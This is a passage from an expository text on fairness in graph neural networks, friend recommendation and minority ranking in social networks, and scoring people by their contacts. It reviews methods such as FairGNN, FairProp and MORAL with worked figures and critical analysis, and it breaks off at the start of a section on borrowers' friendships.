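Dai and Wang (2020) demonstrated the problem on real data in *Say No to the Discrimination* and proposed a remedy called FairGNN. They predicted users' fields of work in two samples of about 67,000 users each from Pokec, the Slovak social network. The sensitive attribute was which of two regions a user came from, and about 96% of ties joined users from the same region.

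They measured unfairness in two ways:

parity gap = |P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1)|

opportunity gap = |P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = 1)|

Here ŷ is the predicted label, y the true label and s the group. The parity gap is the difference between the groups' chances of getting a particular prediction. The opportunity gap is the same difference among people for whom that prediction would be correct.

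Only the opportunity gap measures unequal error. The parity gap can be large even when every prediction is correct. Qian and colleagues collected a Twitter network of 3,508 professional athletes, in which 92% of the white players played baseball and 93% of the black players played basketball. Predicting every player's sport correctly would give a parity gap of about 86 percentage points. A model that didn't use network ties was right 67% of the time, with a parity gap of 30 points and an opportunity gap of 9.0. A GCN was right 95% of the time, with a parity gap of 81 points and an opportunity gap of 3.5. Choosing the model with the smaller parity gap would have meant choosing the one with lower accuracy and more unequal error. Parity is a more sensible goal where the labels may reflect past discrimination, as in records of who got a job or a loan.

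On Pokec, ties made predictions more accurate but less equal. In the Pokec-z sample, a model without ties was right 65.3% of the time, and a GCN, which uses ties, was right 70.2% of the time. The parity gap rose from 3.8 to 9.9 points, and the opportunity gap rose from 2.2 to 9.1.

FairGNN adds two models to the one that predicts the field of work. The first, a graph neural network, estimates users' regions, because Dai and Wang assumed that a company would know the regions of only a few users (200 in this test). Its AUC was 0.80, compared with 0.69 for a version that ignored ties, so data on friendships helped to estimate a user's region.

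The second is an adversary, which learns to predict a user's region from the final list of numbers in the main model. The main model is trained both to predict the field of work correctly and to make the adversary fail. If no adversary could beat chance, the lists would contain no information about region, and neither would predictions based on them. Another penalty discourages covariance between the predictions and the estimated regions. With these additions, the GCN was right 70.0% of the time on Pokec-z, and the two gaps fell to 0.9 and 1.7 points.

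Dai and Wang also proved that a perfectly trained FairGNN has no parity gap even if some of the estimated regions are wrong. The proof assumes that, among users from the same region, errors in the estimates are unrelated to the main model's lists. They argue that this generally holds because the two models share no weights. But both models use the same profiles and ties. A user whose friends mostly live in the other region is likely to have both a wrong estimate and an unusual list, so the assumption is doubtful for such users.

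In later tests, FairGNN also narrows the parity gap, but the loss in predictive performance varies between studies. The table compares Dai and Wang's results with those of Qian and colleagues and of Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024). The 2024 paper, *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning*, covers ten methods and seven datasets. Each cell gives the figure for a plain GCN and then for FairGNN, with AUC as a percentage.

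| Test | AUC, Pokec-z | Parity gap, Pokec-z | AUC, Pokec-n | Parity gap, Pokec-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and Wang | 77.2 → 76.7 | 9.9 → 0.9 | 75.1 → 74.9 | 9.6 → 0.8 |
| Qian and colleagues | 74.9 → 70.7 | 4.8 → 2.4 | 74.9 → 70.4 | 7.8 → 5.8 |
| Dong and colleagues | 64.2 → 69.5 | 10.4 → 2.1 | 67.1 → 68.5 | 14.7 → 8.1 |

Some of the disagreement may come from the rule for choosing when to stop training. Qian and colleagues took the fairest version of each model among those whose scores were within 5% to 10% of its best, which accepts some loss of accuracy. When they trained another fairness method, NIFTY, on German credit data, the parity gap was 2.6, 5.6 or 8.2 points, depending only on the stopping rule. In their tests on Pokec-n, a model that didn't use network ties did about as well as FairGNN, with 67.4% accuracy and a parity gap of 6.6 points, compared with 65.7% and 5.8 points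 for FairGNN.

### When dissimilar friends harm accuracy

Researchers first blamed many wrong predictions on ties between dissimilar people. *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) argued that many models fail when ties mostly join people with different labels, because the models assume that friends are alike. It recommended keeping a person's own list separate from the average of their friends' lists, looking beyond direct friends, and combining the results of every round. Models using at least some of these designs did up to 27% better on such networks.

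Ma and colleagues showed that dissimilar friends can be just as informative as similar ones. In their simplest example, every tie joins a blue node, whose only feature is 0, to an orange node, whose feature is 1. Averaging the neighbours' features gives every blue node a 1 and every orange node a 0, so a model can still tell them apart perfectly. They also tested Chameleon and Squirrel, two benchmark networks where less than a quarter of ties join nodes with the same label. An ordinary GCN was right 68% of the time on Chameleon and 54% on Squirrel, compared with 48% and 32% for a model that ignored ties. The GCN also beat H2GCN, the model designed for such networks in the 2020 paper.

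A GCN needs nodes with the same label to have similar neighbourhoods, and nodes with different labels to have different ones. If two labels are equally common and a share h of each person's friends have the same label as that person, averaging features over d friends multiplies the gap between the labels' average features by 2h − 1 and divides the noise by √d. With ten friends and h at 0.9, the gap becomes 2.5 times as large relative to the noise. It is just as large when h is 0.1, but the order of the labels is reversed. When h is 0.5, the gap is zero regardless of the number of friends.

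Including a person's own list in the average changes this slightly. If their only friend has the opposite label, the two lists cancel out. *Beyond Fixed Depth* (2025) finds that people with mostly dissimilar friends are hard to classify if they have few friends but not if they have many. People with an even mix become harder to classify as they gain friends, because their own data make up less of the average.

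*ASEHybrid* (2026) therefore uses label informativeness, the share of the uncertainty about a person's label that is removed by knowing one neighbour's label. It is 1 in the blue and orange network, even though no tie there joins nodes of the same colour, and 0.21 in the example network if the label is the group. According to the paper, label informativeness tracks the accuracy of graph neural networks much better than homophily does.

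Suppose most people in a network share a label with 90% of their friends, but a few share a label with only 10% of theirs. A model trained on this network will learn to predict that people are like their friends, and it will make confident but wrong predictions about those few.

### Local homophily and unfair predictions

Local homophily is the share of a person's ties that go to people with the same label. If the label is the group itself, local homophily in the example network averages 0.6 for the minority, 0.9 for the majority and 0.84 overall. Minority members are therefore less like most of the people a model is trained on. Their lower local homophily is also why a majority vote among their neighbours misclassifies them more often. *On Performance Discrepancies Across Local Homophily Levels in Graph Neural Networks* (2023) predicts lower accuracy for people with unusually dissimilar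 neighbours in a strongly homophilous network, and for people with unusually similar neighbours in a weakly homophilous one.

In *Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness*, Loveland and Koutra (2024) examined whether such departures also make predictions unfair. They prepared three networks and tested seven models on each. In the ordinary test, they divided people at random into training and test sets. In the shifted test, they trained mostly on people with common levels of local homophily and tested mostly on people with rare ones. In both tests, they subtracted the parity gap of a model that ignores ties from each model's parity gap. The last column shows how much this difference rose from the ordinary test to the shifted one, averaged over the seven models.

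| Network | People | Label to predict | Sensitive attribute | Same-label ties | Change in parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolokers-Fair (crowdsourcing workers) | 11,758 | Banned or not | Main language English or not | 58% | +8.6 points |
| FB-Penn94-Fair (students on Facebook) | 7,016 | One of five majors | Gender | 39% | −3.4 points |
| Pokec-Fair (Pokec users) | 69,949 | One of five kinds of job | Gender | 38% | +13.6 points |

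The average rise was 6.3 points. It was larger in networks where the training and test groups differed more in local homophily, but three networks are too few to establish a trend.

The abstract reports that fairness drops by up to 24% on real data. This figure comes from a version of FairGNN on Pokec-Fair. FairGNN's parity gap was 70 points smaller than that of the model without ties in the ordinary test, and 46 points smaller in the shifted test. It lost about a third of its advantage but remained much fairer than the model without ties. The harm is clearer for GraphSAGE, which has no fairness correction. Its gap went from 15 points smaller than that of the model without ties to 8 points larger.

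Loveland and Koutra also give a theorem about how the shift affects fairness. Their imaginary training data contain n people. Of these, k have label 0 and all belong to group 0, while the rest have label 1 and all belong to group 1. The model then scores two new people who both have label 0 but belong to different groups. The difference between their expected scores for the correct label is

[μₛ²k / n(μₗ² + μₛ²)] × [1 + d(2h + 2α − 1)] / [1 + d(2h − 1)],

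where μₗ and μₛ are the strengths of the label and group signals in people's data, d is the number of ties per person, h is the average homophily in training, and α is how far the two new people's local homophily departs from it. (The steps of the proof seem to give twice this value, which makes no difference to what follows.)

The formula implies unequal treatment even when α is zero, although Loveland and Koutra read it as showing that unequal treatment arises when α is not zero. When α is zero, the second fraction is 1 and the difference is μₛ²k / n(μₗ² + μₛ²). This is positive whenever the data contain a group signal, so the shift changes a gap that already exists. The gap arises because label and group always coincide in training, so the model cannot learn which of them matters. The features of a person with label 0 in group 1 conflict, and the model gives the correct label a lower score,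 however typical the person's friends are.

A local homophily below h can also shrink the gap. With ten ties per person and an h of 0.8, the gap is 1.6 times as large for people whose friends all share their label as for people whose local homophily is 0.8. The gap falls to zero at a local homophily of 0.45 and reverses below that, but the reversed gap is larger than the gap at 0.8 only when local homophily is below 0.1. The formula therefore does not explain why people with moderately dissimilar friends should get less fair predictions in networks with strong homophily.

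Loveland and Koutra did find such an effect when they rewired their three networks so that people had mostly similar or mostly dissimilar neighbours. In the networks with strong homophily, testing on people with dissimilar neighbours raised the parity gap by 8.8 points on average. In those with weak homophily, testing on people with similar neighbours lowered it by 5.4 points. These people were about as unusual for their network, so being unusual cannot be the whole explanation.

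In *Disentangling Homophily and Rarity*, Ness, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) tested six models on five datasets and found that nodes with similar neighbours tend to be easier to classify, even when they are rare. Retraining only a model's last layer often recovered the information needed to classify nodes with dissimilar neighbours. In those cases, message passing had preserved the information, but the original last layer had not learned to use it. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), an overview of the field, still describes the role of homophily as unsettled.

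### Remedies and what they cost

The comparison by Dong and colleagues shows how much the remedies differ on a single dataset, Pokec-n. DeepWalk and its two variants describe people by random walks along their ties and ignore their profiles, while the other methods use both ties and profiles.

| Method | What it changes | AUC | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk | Nothing | 61.9 | 5.9 |
| FairWalk | Balances the walks' steps between groups | 61.5 | 0.3 |
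| CrossWalk | Steers walks across group boundaries | 63.0 | 0.2 |
| GCN | Nothing | 67.1 | 14.7 |
| FairGNN | Trains against an adversary | 68.5 | 8.1 |
| NIFTY | Penalises predictions that change with the sensitive attribute | 66.8 | 2.4 |
| FairVGNN | Masks profile data related to the group | 70.1 | 5.3 |
| EDITS and FairEdit | Edit the network | Out of memory | Out of memory |

No method was best on everything. FairWalk and CrossWalk had the smallest parity gaps here, but across the seven datasets they usually predicted less well than the graph neural networks. Most of the fair graph neural networks took noticeably longer to run than a plain one. Each figure averages only three runs, so the difference between 0.2 and 0.3 is not meaningful.

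Editing ties is the most direct remedy, but it discards a lot of information. Making ties in the example network independent of group by deletion alone would mean removing 2,500 of the 5,000 ties. The average minority member would lose five of their six ties within the minority, and with them any information those friends could provide about, for example, the person's line of work. Choosing which ties to change also requires a very large computation, so EDITS and FairEdit ran out of memory on both Pokec samples.

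Reweighting keeps every tie but changes how much it counts. FairWalk makes a walk equally likely to step to either group. If a majority member has nine majority friends and one minority friend, half of the steps from that member go to the minority friend instead of a tenth. This makes the groups' neighbourhoods look alike, but it also gives a single friend great influence over the prediction. AUC fell by less than two points on the two Pokec samples, but from 87 to 72 on a dataset of defendants.

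Adversarial training does not change the network's ties, but training two models against each other is unstable. Dai and Wang added the covariance penalty to FairGNN partly for this reason.

*FairProp* (Kariotakis and Konar, 2026) changes message passing itself instead of using an adversary. After each round, it adds to every person's list the difference between the overall average and the average for that person's group, so that all groups have the same average. On Pokec-n, this reduced the parity gap from 6.6 to 0.2 points, while accuracy fell from 67.7% to 67.3%. On Pokec-z, the gap fell from 5.2 to 0.7 points and accuracy from 67.6% to 67.2%. Accuracy suffered more on German credit data when the model predicted a number instead of a category. The gap between the groups' average predictions fell from 0.089 to zero, but the average error rose from 0.404 to 0.481.

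Two groups can have the same average score and still get different predictions. Suppose both groups' scores are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 in the first group and 2 in the second. A model that approves everyone who scores above 1 will approve about 16% of the first group and 31% of the second. FairProp therefore has an optional penalty on the spread within groups, though Kariotakis and Konar got the results above without it.

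The correction also changes small groups more. In the example network, the overall average is close to the majority's, so FairProp moves minority members' lists four times as far as majority members'. Kariotakis and Konar show in a simplified case that correcting only once, after the last round, would cause a loss of accuracy almost entirely in the minority. Unlike FairGNN, FairProp also needs to know everyone's group.

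A company that does not know its users' groups could start with the model's design. Loveland and colleagues compared models that keep a person's own list separate from their friends' lists with models that blend them. The models that kept the lists separate were fairer on average, by up to 25% for people with dissimilar neighbours, without performing worse. In the later tests by Loveland and Koutra, LINKX, another design for networks with dissimilar neighbours, ranked first on all three networks at keeping its parity gap small under the shift.

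Sometimes nobody has recorded the ties, and an analyst has to estimate them from data about the people. In *Estimating Fair Graphs from Graph-Stationary Data*, Navarro, Buciulea and colleagues (2025) developed methods that do this while limiting how much the estimated ties depend on group. They found that how much accuracy is lost depends on the true network, and that none need be lost if the true ties are already balanced. The example network has only 800 ties between the groups. An estimate of it with 5,000 ties and chance-level mixing would contain 1,600 ties between the groups, so at least 800 of those would be false.

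*A Boolean Function-Theoretic Framework for Expressivity in GNNs* (2026) points out that most methods assume a single known sensitive attribute and ignore overlapping groups. Suppose a model approves 60% of men and 40% of women in one region, and 40% of men and 60% of women in another, with all four groups the same size. The approval rate is 50% for men, for women and for each region, so the parity gaps by sex and by region are both zero, although women in the first region are approved much less often than men there.

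### Doubts about the benchmarks

Some of the networks used to test these methods contain no social ties. The German credit, bail and credit default datasets began as tables of individuals. *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning* (2021) turned them into networks by linking people with similar records. In the bail data, two defendants are linked if their similarity reaches 60% of the maximum.

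Such ties mostly repeat what the profiles already contain. On the bail data, Qian and colleagues found that a model that ignored ties was right 88% of the time and had a parity gap of 0.8 points. A GCN and FairGNN were each right about 84.5% of the time, with gaps of more than 7 points. On the credit default data, the model that ignored ties was also more accurate and fairer than either. A fairness method can therefore look successful on these datasets by narrowing a gap that message passing widened without improving accuracy.

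This weakens part of the evidence for newer methods too. FairProp's four classification tests included the bail and credit default data. On the bail data, FairProp was right 67% of the time, compared with the 88% that Qian and colleagues got without using ties, although the two studies may have used different amounts of training data.

Pokec records real friendships, but Loveland and Koutra note that the public benchmark gives labels and sensitive attributes for only about 1% of users, with no way to recover the rest. Their own version uses gender instead of region. Qian and colleagues added their network of athletes and another of 6,951 Twitter users in computer science or psychology. These are better tests of whether a model can use ties fairly, but institutions don't decide a person's sport or field of work. Of the new real-world datasets, only Tolokers-Fair involves a decision an institution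 makes about a person, which is whether to ban them.

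## Friend recommendation and ranking: what happens to minorities

Link prediction estimates which missing ties exist or will form. Social networking sites use it to suggest people a user might add, so it can change a person's ties, unlike a model that only predicts someone's job or region. The resulting ties become data for the next round of suggestions. Sites also rank people, for example by number of followers, and people near the top are easier to find and so gain more followers.

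Homophily alone does not lower a minority's position in a ranking by number of ties. In the example network, minority and majority members both average ten ties. If individual differences are due to chance, minority members will make up about 20% of the people at the top, even though the Coleman index is 0.5. They rank lower only if they average fewer ties than the majority, which depends on how the network grows.

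### Popularity and similarity

Karimi, Génois and colleagues (2018), in *Homophily influences ranking of minorities in social networks*, studied a network that grows by one person at a time, with each newcomer making a fixed number of ties. The chance of choosing a particular person is proportional to that person's existing number of ties, multiplied by a weight h if the two belong to the same group and 1 − h if they do not. At h = 0.5, group makes no difference. At h = 0.8, a newcomer is four times as likely to choose a given member of their own group as an equally popular person outside it, but the share of their ties inside the group need not be 80%.

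Solving the model's equations for a minority of 20% gives these results:

| Weight h | Minority's share of all tie ends | Growth in an early minority member's ties | Growth in an early majority member's ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | × 40 | × 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 41% | × 32 | × 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 20% | × 10 | × 10 |
| 0.8 | 16% | × 5.8 | × 11 |
| 0.9 | 17% | × 7.2 | × 11 |
| 1 | 20% | × 10 | × 10 |

The last two columns show the factor by which a person's ties grow as the network becomes 100 times larger. The minority does very well when everyone seeks out the other group, because many majority newcomers link to a few minority members. It does worst when h is about 0.8. Majority newcomers then mostly ignore the minority, and *Minorities in networks and algorithms* (2022) explains that many minority newcomers also choose majority members, because those members are popular. At 0.8, only 44% of minority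 newcomers' ties go to the minority, despite their four-to-one preference for their own group.

The disadvantage is greater at the top. If newcomers make ten ties each and h is 0.8, a person needs about 31 ties to be in the top tenth. About 5% of the minority and 11% of the majority get there, so the minority fills only a tenth of the top places. Karimi and colleagues suggest that a ranking algorithm could correct for this with a different cut-off for each group. By the model's growth rates, 24 ties for the minority and 33 for the majority would do it. (The cut-offs in their own example, 14 and 22, look too low, since the average person in that network has 20 ties.)

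Complete segregation restores the minority's rank, as the last row shows, but no information can then pass between the groups. In simulations with 2,000 people, news took much longer to cross between groups once h reached 0.9.

The model fits four real networks reasonably well. Among 280,200 computer scientists who publish together, 22% were women, h was about 0.57, and women were slightly under-represented among those with the most ties. A network of citations between 1,853 physics papers was far more segregated, and the smaller field, with 37% of the papers, was strongly under-represented among those with the most ties. The test is not very demanding, though, because the researchers estimated h from the same ties whose distribution they then compared with the model.

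A minority can rank as well as the majority if it is more homophilous. *Inequality and inequity in network-based ranking and recommendation algorithms* found this for PageRank, which scores people by how many important people link to them. When both groups are equally homophilous, the minority ranks lower.

Missing data can also lower a minority's rank. If a dataset omits a fifth of the ties between groups in the example network, the average minority member loses 0.8 ties and the average majority member only 0.2. *Minority Representation in Network Rankings* (Shen, MacDonald and Kolaczyk, 2025) presents a statistical correction for such errors, but it needs repeated observations of the same network. The paper also describes two views of fairness: either recorded scores reflect real importance, so an unequal ranking may be fair, or the groups are equally important, so the top of the list should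 match their shares of the population. We can't choose between these views from the data alone, because a group with few recorded ties may really have few or may have many that nobody recorded.

### The homophily trap

Oliveira, Neuhäuser and Karimi (2024), in *Stronger together?*, studied what happens when minority members become more inclined to form ties with each other, leaving out the effect of popularity. In their model, if the chance of a tie between two minority members rises by one percentage point, minority members' inclination towards the majority falls by one point. The chance of a tie between a minority member and a majority member falls by half a point, because it depends equally on both sides' inclinations.

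In a network of 1,000 people with a minority of 200, each minority member then gains about two ties inside the group (1% of 199) and loses four outside it (0.5% of 800). Each majority member loses one, so the minority falls further behind by about one tie per person. With a minority of 300, each minority member gains about three ties and loses 3.5, while each majority member loses 1.5, so the minority narrows the gap by about one tie per person.

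In general, a small increase in the minority's homophily changes the difference between the two averages at a rate of

2Nf − N/2 − 1,

where N is the number of people and f is the minority's share. In a large network this is zero when f is 25%. Below that size, Oliveira and colleagues say, a minority is in a "homophily trap", where ties inside the group cost it visibility. The threshold does not depend on how homophilous the majority is.

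The 25% figure applies only to the gap between the groups. The paper also says that more homophily raises the minority's average number of ties when the minority is 30% of the network. But by the paper's formulas, the average still falls at that share, by half a tie in the example above, and rises only when the minority is more than a third of the network.

The trap also depends on how many ties outside the group people give up for each tie inside it. A minority of 200 gives up four outside ties for two inside ones because the model exchanges the probability of one kind of tie for the probability of the other, and there are four times as many people outside. If people have time for only a fixed number of friends, there is no trap. In the example network, if each minority member replaces one majority friend with a minority friend, they still have ten ties, while the average majority member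 drops to 9.75. Oliveira and colleagues call the threshold universal, but it holds only where exchanging probabilities is realistic, perhaps at a large gathering where people talk to whomever they meet.

### Five ways to suggest a contact

Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues (2022), in *Link recommendations*, simulated five common recommenders, none of which uses people's group labels:

| Recommender | Whom it suggests to a user |
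|---|---|
| Friends of friends | The person at the end of the most two-step paths from the user |
| Personalised PageRank | The person most often visited by a random walk that keeps returning to the user |
| Who-to-follow (from Twitter) | Someone followed by the accounts that such a walk visits most |
| Common-followed | Someone who follows many of the same people as the user |
| Node2Vec | Someone whose position in the network, summarised as a list of numbers, is most like the user's |

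The simulated networks had 1,000 people, 30% of them in the minority, and one-way links formed by popularity and similarity. In each of 30 rounds, everyone accepted one suggestion and dropped one existing link at random. The minority's visibility was its share of the top 10% of people by PageRank.

All five recommenders closed triangles, and all except Node2Vec made popular people more popular. When both groups had a weight of 0.8, the three that follow chains of links (friends of friends, PageRank and who-to-follow) directed more links to the majority and reduced the minority's visibility. When the majority's weight was 0.7 and the minority's 0.9, the same three added links within the minority and could raise its visibility.

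The growth rule explains why such a small change matters. Under this rule, the minority receives about 17% of all links in the long run in the first case and 44% in the second. A walk along existing links tends to end at people who already receive many links, so these recommenders favour whichever group is ahead in links.

Common-followed and Node2Vec increased links within the minority in both cases. Ferrara and colleagues conclude that this causes segregation, but they also report that both methods reduced the majority's share of links within its own group when the majority was homophilous. If so, both groups were linking more to the minority, which makes the minority more visible without clearly making the network more segregated.

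Real users turn down many suggestions. Ferrara and colleagues cite earlier work in which the rule for accepting suggestions made little difference to unequal exposure. In one such study, *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems* (2021), simulated users could reject suggestions, and the system never repeated the rejected ones. Ferrara and colleagues report that the minority's homophily affected how quickly the inequality grew, and the minority's size affected how large it became. Acceptance matters more for segregation.

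### When friends of friends increase segregation

Suggesting a random friend of a friend does not necessarily make a network more segregated. In the example network, friends of friends are from different groups more often than existing friends are. Similar people who share a friend have usually become friends already, so people who share a friend but are not yet friends are often from different groups.

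Abebe and colleagues also showed this for a growing network. Suppose each newcomer to a network of two groups first makes four friends in their own group and one in the other, then adds five friends of those friends, 70% of them through the four in their own group. By their formula, 31% of all ties eventually connect the two groups, compared with 20% if newcomers stop after the first step. Their theory closely matched a network of more than 1.5 million academic papers, where authors often find one paper through another's references.

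Sites rarely choose among friends of friends at random, though. Many put people with the most mutual friends first. The effect is easy to calculate for the example network if ties are otherwise independent:

| Pairs who are not yet friends | Same group, all pairs | Minority user: suggestions from the minority | Majority user: suggestions from the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one mutual friend | 76% | 38% | 85% |
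| At least two | 82% | 61% | 89% |
| At least three | 88% | 81% | 92% |
| For comparison, existing friends | 84% | 60% | 90% |

A friend recommendation list that requires three mutual friends is more segregated than the network it comes from, and the increase is much greater for the minority. Real friendships come in clusters, which would probably strengthen the effect.

Selective acceptance, which Asikainen and colleagues built into their model, can also reverse the result. If users accept suggestions of people from their own group twice as often as suggestions of people from other groups, 86% of the accepted suggestions are within groups, even when the site chooses friends of friends at random. The result reverses when the preference exceeds about 1.7 to one.

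By contrast, if majority members are more popular, ranking by popularity recommends more of them to both groups. This makes the minority's ties more mixed and the majority's less mixed, and it makes minority members less visible.

### Separating users' choices from the recommender's effect

If a network becomes more segregated after a site starts making suggestions, users' own habits may be responsible. Perez, Romero and colleagues (2026), in *How Predicted Links Influence Network Evolution*, tried to separate the two with a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. In the version they fitted, the rate of contact between two groups is

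rate = μ + the sum, over past contacts between them, of α × e^(−β × time since that contact).

The baseline μ is the rate of contact without feedback, and α is how much each contact raises the rate of later ones. If α is smaller than β, the rate settles at μ / (1 − α/β). Suppose the baseline is six contacts an hour within groups and four between them, β is 1, and α is 0.5 within groups and 0.25 between them. The rates settle at 12 and 5.3, so feedback raises the within-group share of contacts from 60% to 69%.

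The researchers then simulated a network with three groups and applied six recommenders. They either left each recommender fixed or retrained it midway on the network it had helped create. The table shows the within-group share of contacts implied by the fitted rates, averaged over ten runs.

| Recommender | Designed for fairness | Fixed | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | No | 75% | 80% |
| CrossWalk | Yes | 73% | 81% |
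| UGE | Yes | 68% | 71% |
| DeBayes | Yes | 64% | 63% |
| Node2Vec | No | 63% | 65% |
| FairDrop | Yes | 63% | 61% |

Perez and colleagues conclude that retraining amplifies homophily when a model has no fairness constraint. Their table only partly supports this. Homophily increased most with CrossWalk, a fairness method, and barely changed with plain Node2Vec, which did about as well as the best fairness methods. The type of recommender seems to matter at least as much as whether its designers aimed at fairness.

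Outside a simulation, the two parts of the model are also hard to interpret. People reply to messages and return to friends without being prompted by a site, and α would include this activity. The baseline, which the paper calls "choice homophily", includes the effects of shared schools and workplaces. When the researchers applied the model to political interactions on Twitter in 2021, within-group activity peaked in July, two months before the German election. They don't claim to know why, and the data could not show whether Twitter's recommender contributed.

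### Fairness in link prediction

Most fairness methods for link prediction compare ties within groups with ties between them. A common goal, dyadic parity, is for a model to predict both kinds at the same rate. Work from 2026 has made two problems with this clearer.

Networks with equal homophily can differ in other ways that affect predictions. Suppose the majority in a network includes a few people with hundreds of ties each, while everyone in the minority has about ten. The numbers of ties within and between groups and the assortativity coefficient can be the same as in a network without these highly connected people, but a recommender that favours popular people will suggest majority members to almost everyone.

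Marey, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily*, generated 1,024 artificial networks for each of three settings, modelled on political blogs, Facebook friendships and scientific co-authorship. Measures of network structure predicted the unfairness of ordinary recommenders almost perfectly, and assortativity alone accounted for 81% to 97% of that predictive power. After statistical adjustment for assortativity, unfairness was still related to differences in popularity, in the mix of people's neighbourhoods and in the flow of information. None of the six fairness methods they tested was robust to all of these differences. Statistical adjustment provides weaker evidence than comparing networks built to have identical homophily, though the artificial networks covered a wide range of structures.

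Parity between same-group and mixed ties can also hide what happens to a minority. In the example network, 12% of ties are within the minority, 72% within the majority and 16% between them. If 84% of suggested pairs are within the majority and 16% are mixed, the suggestions match the network's 84% share of same-group ties but never introduce two minority members to each other.

A method called MORAL addresses this by training a separate model for each of the three kinds of pair and merging their lists. At each position, it takes the next pair from the list that keeps the running proportions closest to those in the original network. In the example, the first 100 suggestions would include about 12 minority pairs, 72 majority pairs and 16 mixed ones.

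Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity*, tried to reproduce the published results and found errors in the original code. For example, it computed the target proportions from people instead of pairs, and it lacked the main fairness measure, NDKL. NDKL is zero when the proportions match the target throughout the list, and it gives more weight to mismatches near the top. After corrections, MORAL's NDKL was between 0.00 and 0.01 on six datasets, and between 75% and 100% of its top 1,000 suggestions were real ties.

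The reproduction confirms that MORAL works as described, but its advantage is much smaller than in the original paper. In that paper, an older method for reordering lists, DetConstSort, got almost none of its top suggestions right on the credit and Facebook data. In the reproduction it was as accurate as MORAL on every dataset and nearly as fair, with scores of 0.01 to 0.03. The test was probably also too easy. Oldenburg and colleagues chose false pairs with the same mix of groups as the real ties, so even a random ordering would have come close to the target. A real site has to choose from pairs without a tie, and in the example network 32% of those are mixed, twice the share among existing ties.

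Oldenburg and colleagues also point out that MORAL aims to avoid amplifying bias, not to correct it. If past discrimination produced the 84% share of ties within groups, suggestions with a perfect score reproduce that share exactly.

### Evidence from real platforms

Most results so far come from simulations, partly because companies keep their recommenders and data private. The studies of real sites that Ferrara and colleagues review mainly concern popularity. After Twitter introduced its who-to-follow suggestions, the most popular users gained substantially more than the average user. Recommendations on Tumblr and Flickr also favoured popular, well-connected people. On an internal IBM social network, the effect on who became central depended on the algorithm.

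Other studies describe inequality without tracing it to recommendations. Karimi and colleagues cite research finding that white men were over-represented among the most-followed people on Twitter. *Chasm in Hegemony* (2021) found that members of a minority and a majority shared chat groups on QQ and WhatsApp less often than expected by chance, but people can join such groups without the company suggesting them. The real-world evidence that recommenders help the already popular is therefore fairly good, but there is little evidence that they segregate people by race or sex.

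Language models are another possible source of bias, because researchers use them to simulate users and companies could use them to suggest contacts. In *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs* (2024), Marios Papachristou and Yuan Yuan found that language models choosing whom to connect with showed homophily, triadic closure and a preference for popular nodes. In *LLMs generate structurally realistic social networks but overestimate political homophily* (2024), Serina Chang and colleagues asked models to generate friendships among people with given demographic traits, and the models produced too many friendships between people with the same politics. A company that tested its recommender on such simulated users would start from a network more politically divided than real ones.

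### Chun's criticism of prediction

The media theorist Wendy Chun objects more broadly in *Discriminating Data* (2021) that network science now treats homophily as an assumption about how people behave instead of something to explain. In her account, this makes segregation caused by housing policy, law or violence look like the result of many people choosing their friends. Researchers train models on data from a segregated past and judge them by how well they reproduce it. Institutions then use the models' predictions to decide who meets whom, and the resulting ties seem to confirm the assumption.

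The usual test of link prediction supports her point about how researchers judge models. Researchers hide some existing ties and count how many the model recovers. If they hide 500 ties from the example network, about 420 are within groups and 80 between them. A recommender that makes 500 suggestions and copies the existing pattern can score 100%. If half its suggestions are mixed, it can get at most 330 right, or 66%, even if every mixed suggestion would have led to a lasting friendship.

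Some computer scientists now hold a similar view. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) argues that a network's structure reflects past constraints and social divisions, so it is not neutral, and that algorithms which optimise for accuracy can push people at the network's edges further out.

One reply is that people can use homophily to predict without believing it is natural or good. Lazarsfeld and Merton called the concept descriptive, and many later researchers have tried to separate preference from opportunity. This answers the charge against careful research, but a site's recommender uses the pattern the same way whatever its designers believe about the cause.

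Prediction doesn't always reproduce segregation. Random friends of friends are more mixed than existing friends, and in Perez and colleagues' simulation the within-group share of contacts ranged from 61% to 81% depending on the recommender. The feedback that Chun describes is therefore possible but not inevitable, and a site can weaken it by ranking its suggestions differently.

Chun also wants to keep using prediction. She compares it with climate models, which forecast warming so that people can prevent it. A site could likewise treat a forecast of growing segregation as a reason to change its suggestions. To test the change, it could assign different recommenders to randomly chosen groups of users and count the lasting new friendships between social groups, instead of checking how many old ties each recommender recovers.

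## Scoring people by their contacts: loan applications and Chicago's police list

A lender may know little about an applicant who has never borrowed, and a police department may want to know who is most likely to be shot. Both can use records of a person's contacts as extra evidence about that person. A wrong inference can lead a lender to refuse someone a loan or police to visit someone's home.

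### What Facebook patented

In August 2015 Facebook obtained a US patent, *Authorization and authentication based on an individual's social network* (Lunt, 2015), on using a person's contacts to decide what to accept from that person. The patent mainly describes a way to block content between two users when the chain of contacts linking them includes an "unauthorized" person, but it also gives lending as an example. In the passage that Fortune (2015) quoted, a lender averages the credit ratings of an applicant's contacts, continues with the application if the average reaches a set minimum, and otherwise rejects it.

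A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, but it is not evidence that anyone uses the invention. Fortune and Consumerist's *Facebook Patent Would Allow Lenders To Determine Creditworthiness* (2015) described what the method would make possible and did not describe any loans decided with it.

Judging applicants by their friends' credit ratings would be crude. Suppose ratings in the example network average 600 in the minority and 700 in the majority, with a standard deviation of 100 in each group, and the lender requires an average of 650 among an applicant's ten friends. If friends' ratings are otherwise unrelated to the applicant's own, 39% of minority members and 89% of majority members pass. If the lender instead required 650 of the applicants themselves, 31% and 69% would pass. Using friends' ratings therefore widens the gap between the groups, and two applicants with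 identical credit records can have very different chances of passing.

### When borrowers choose their friends

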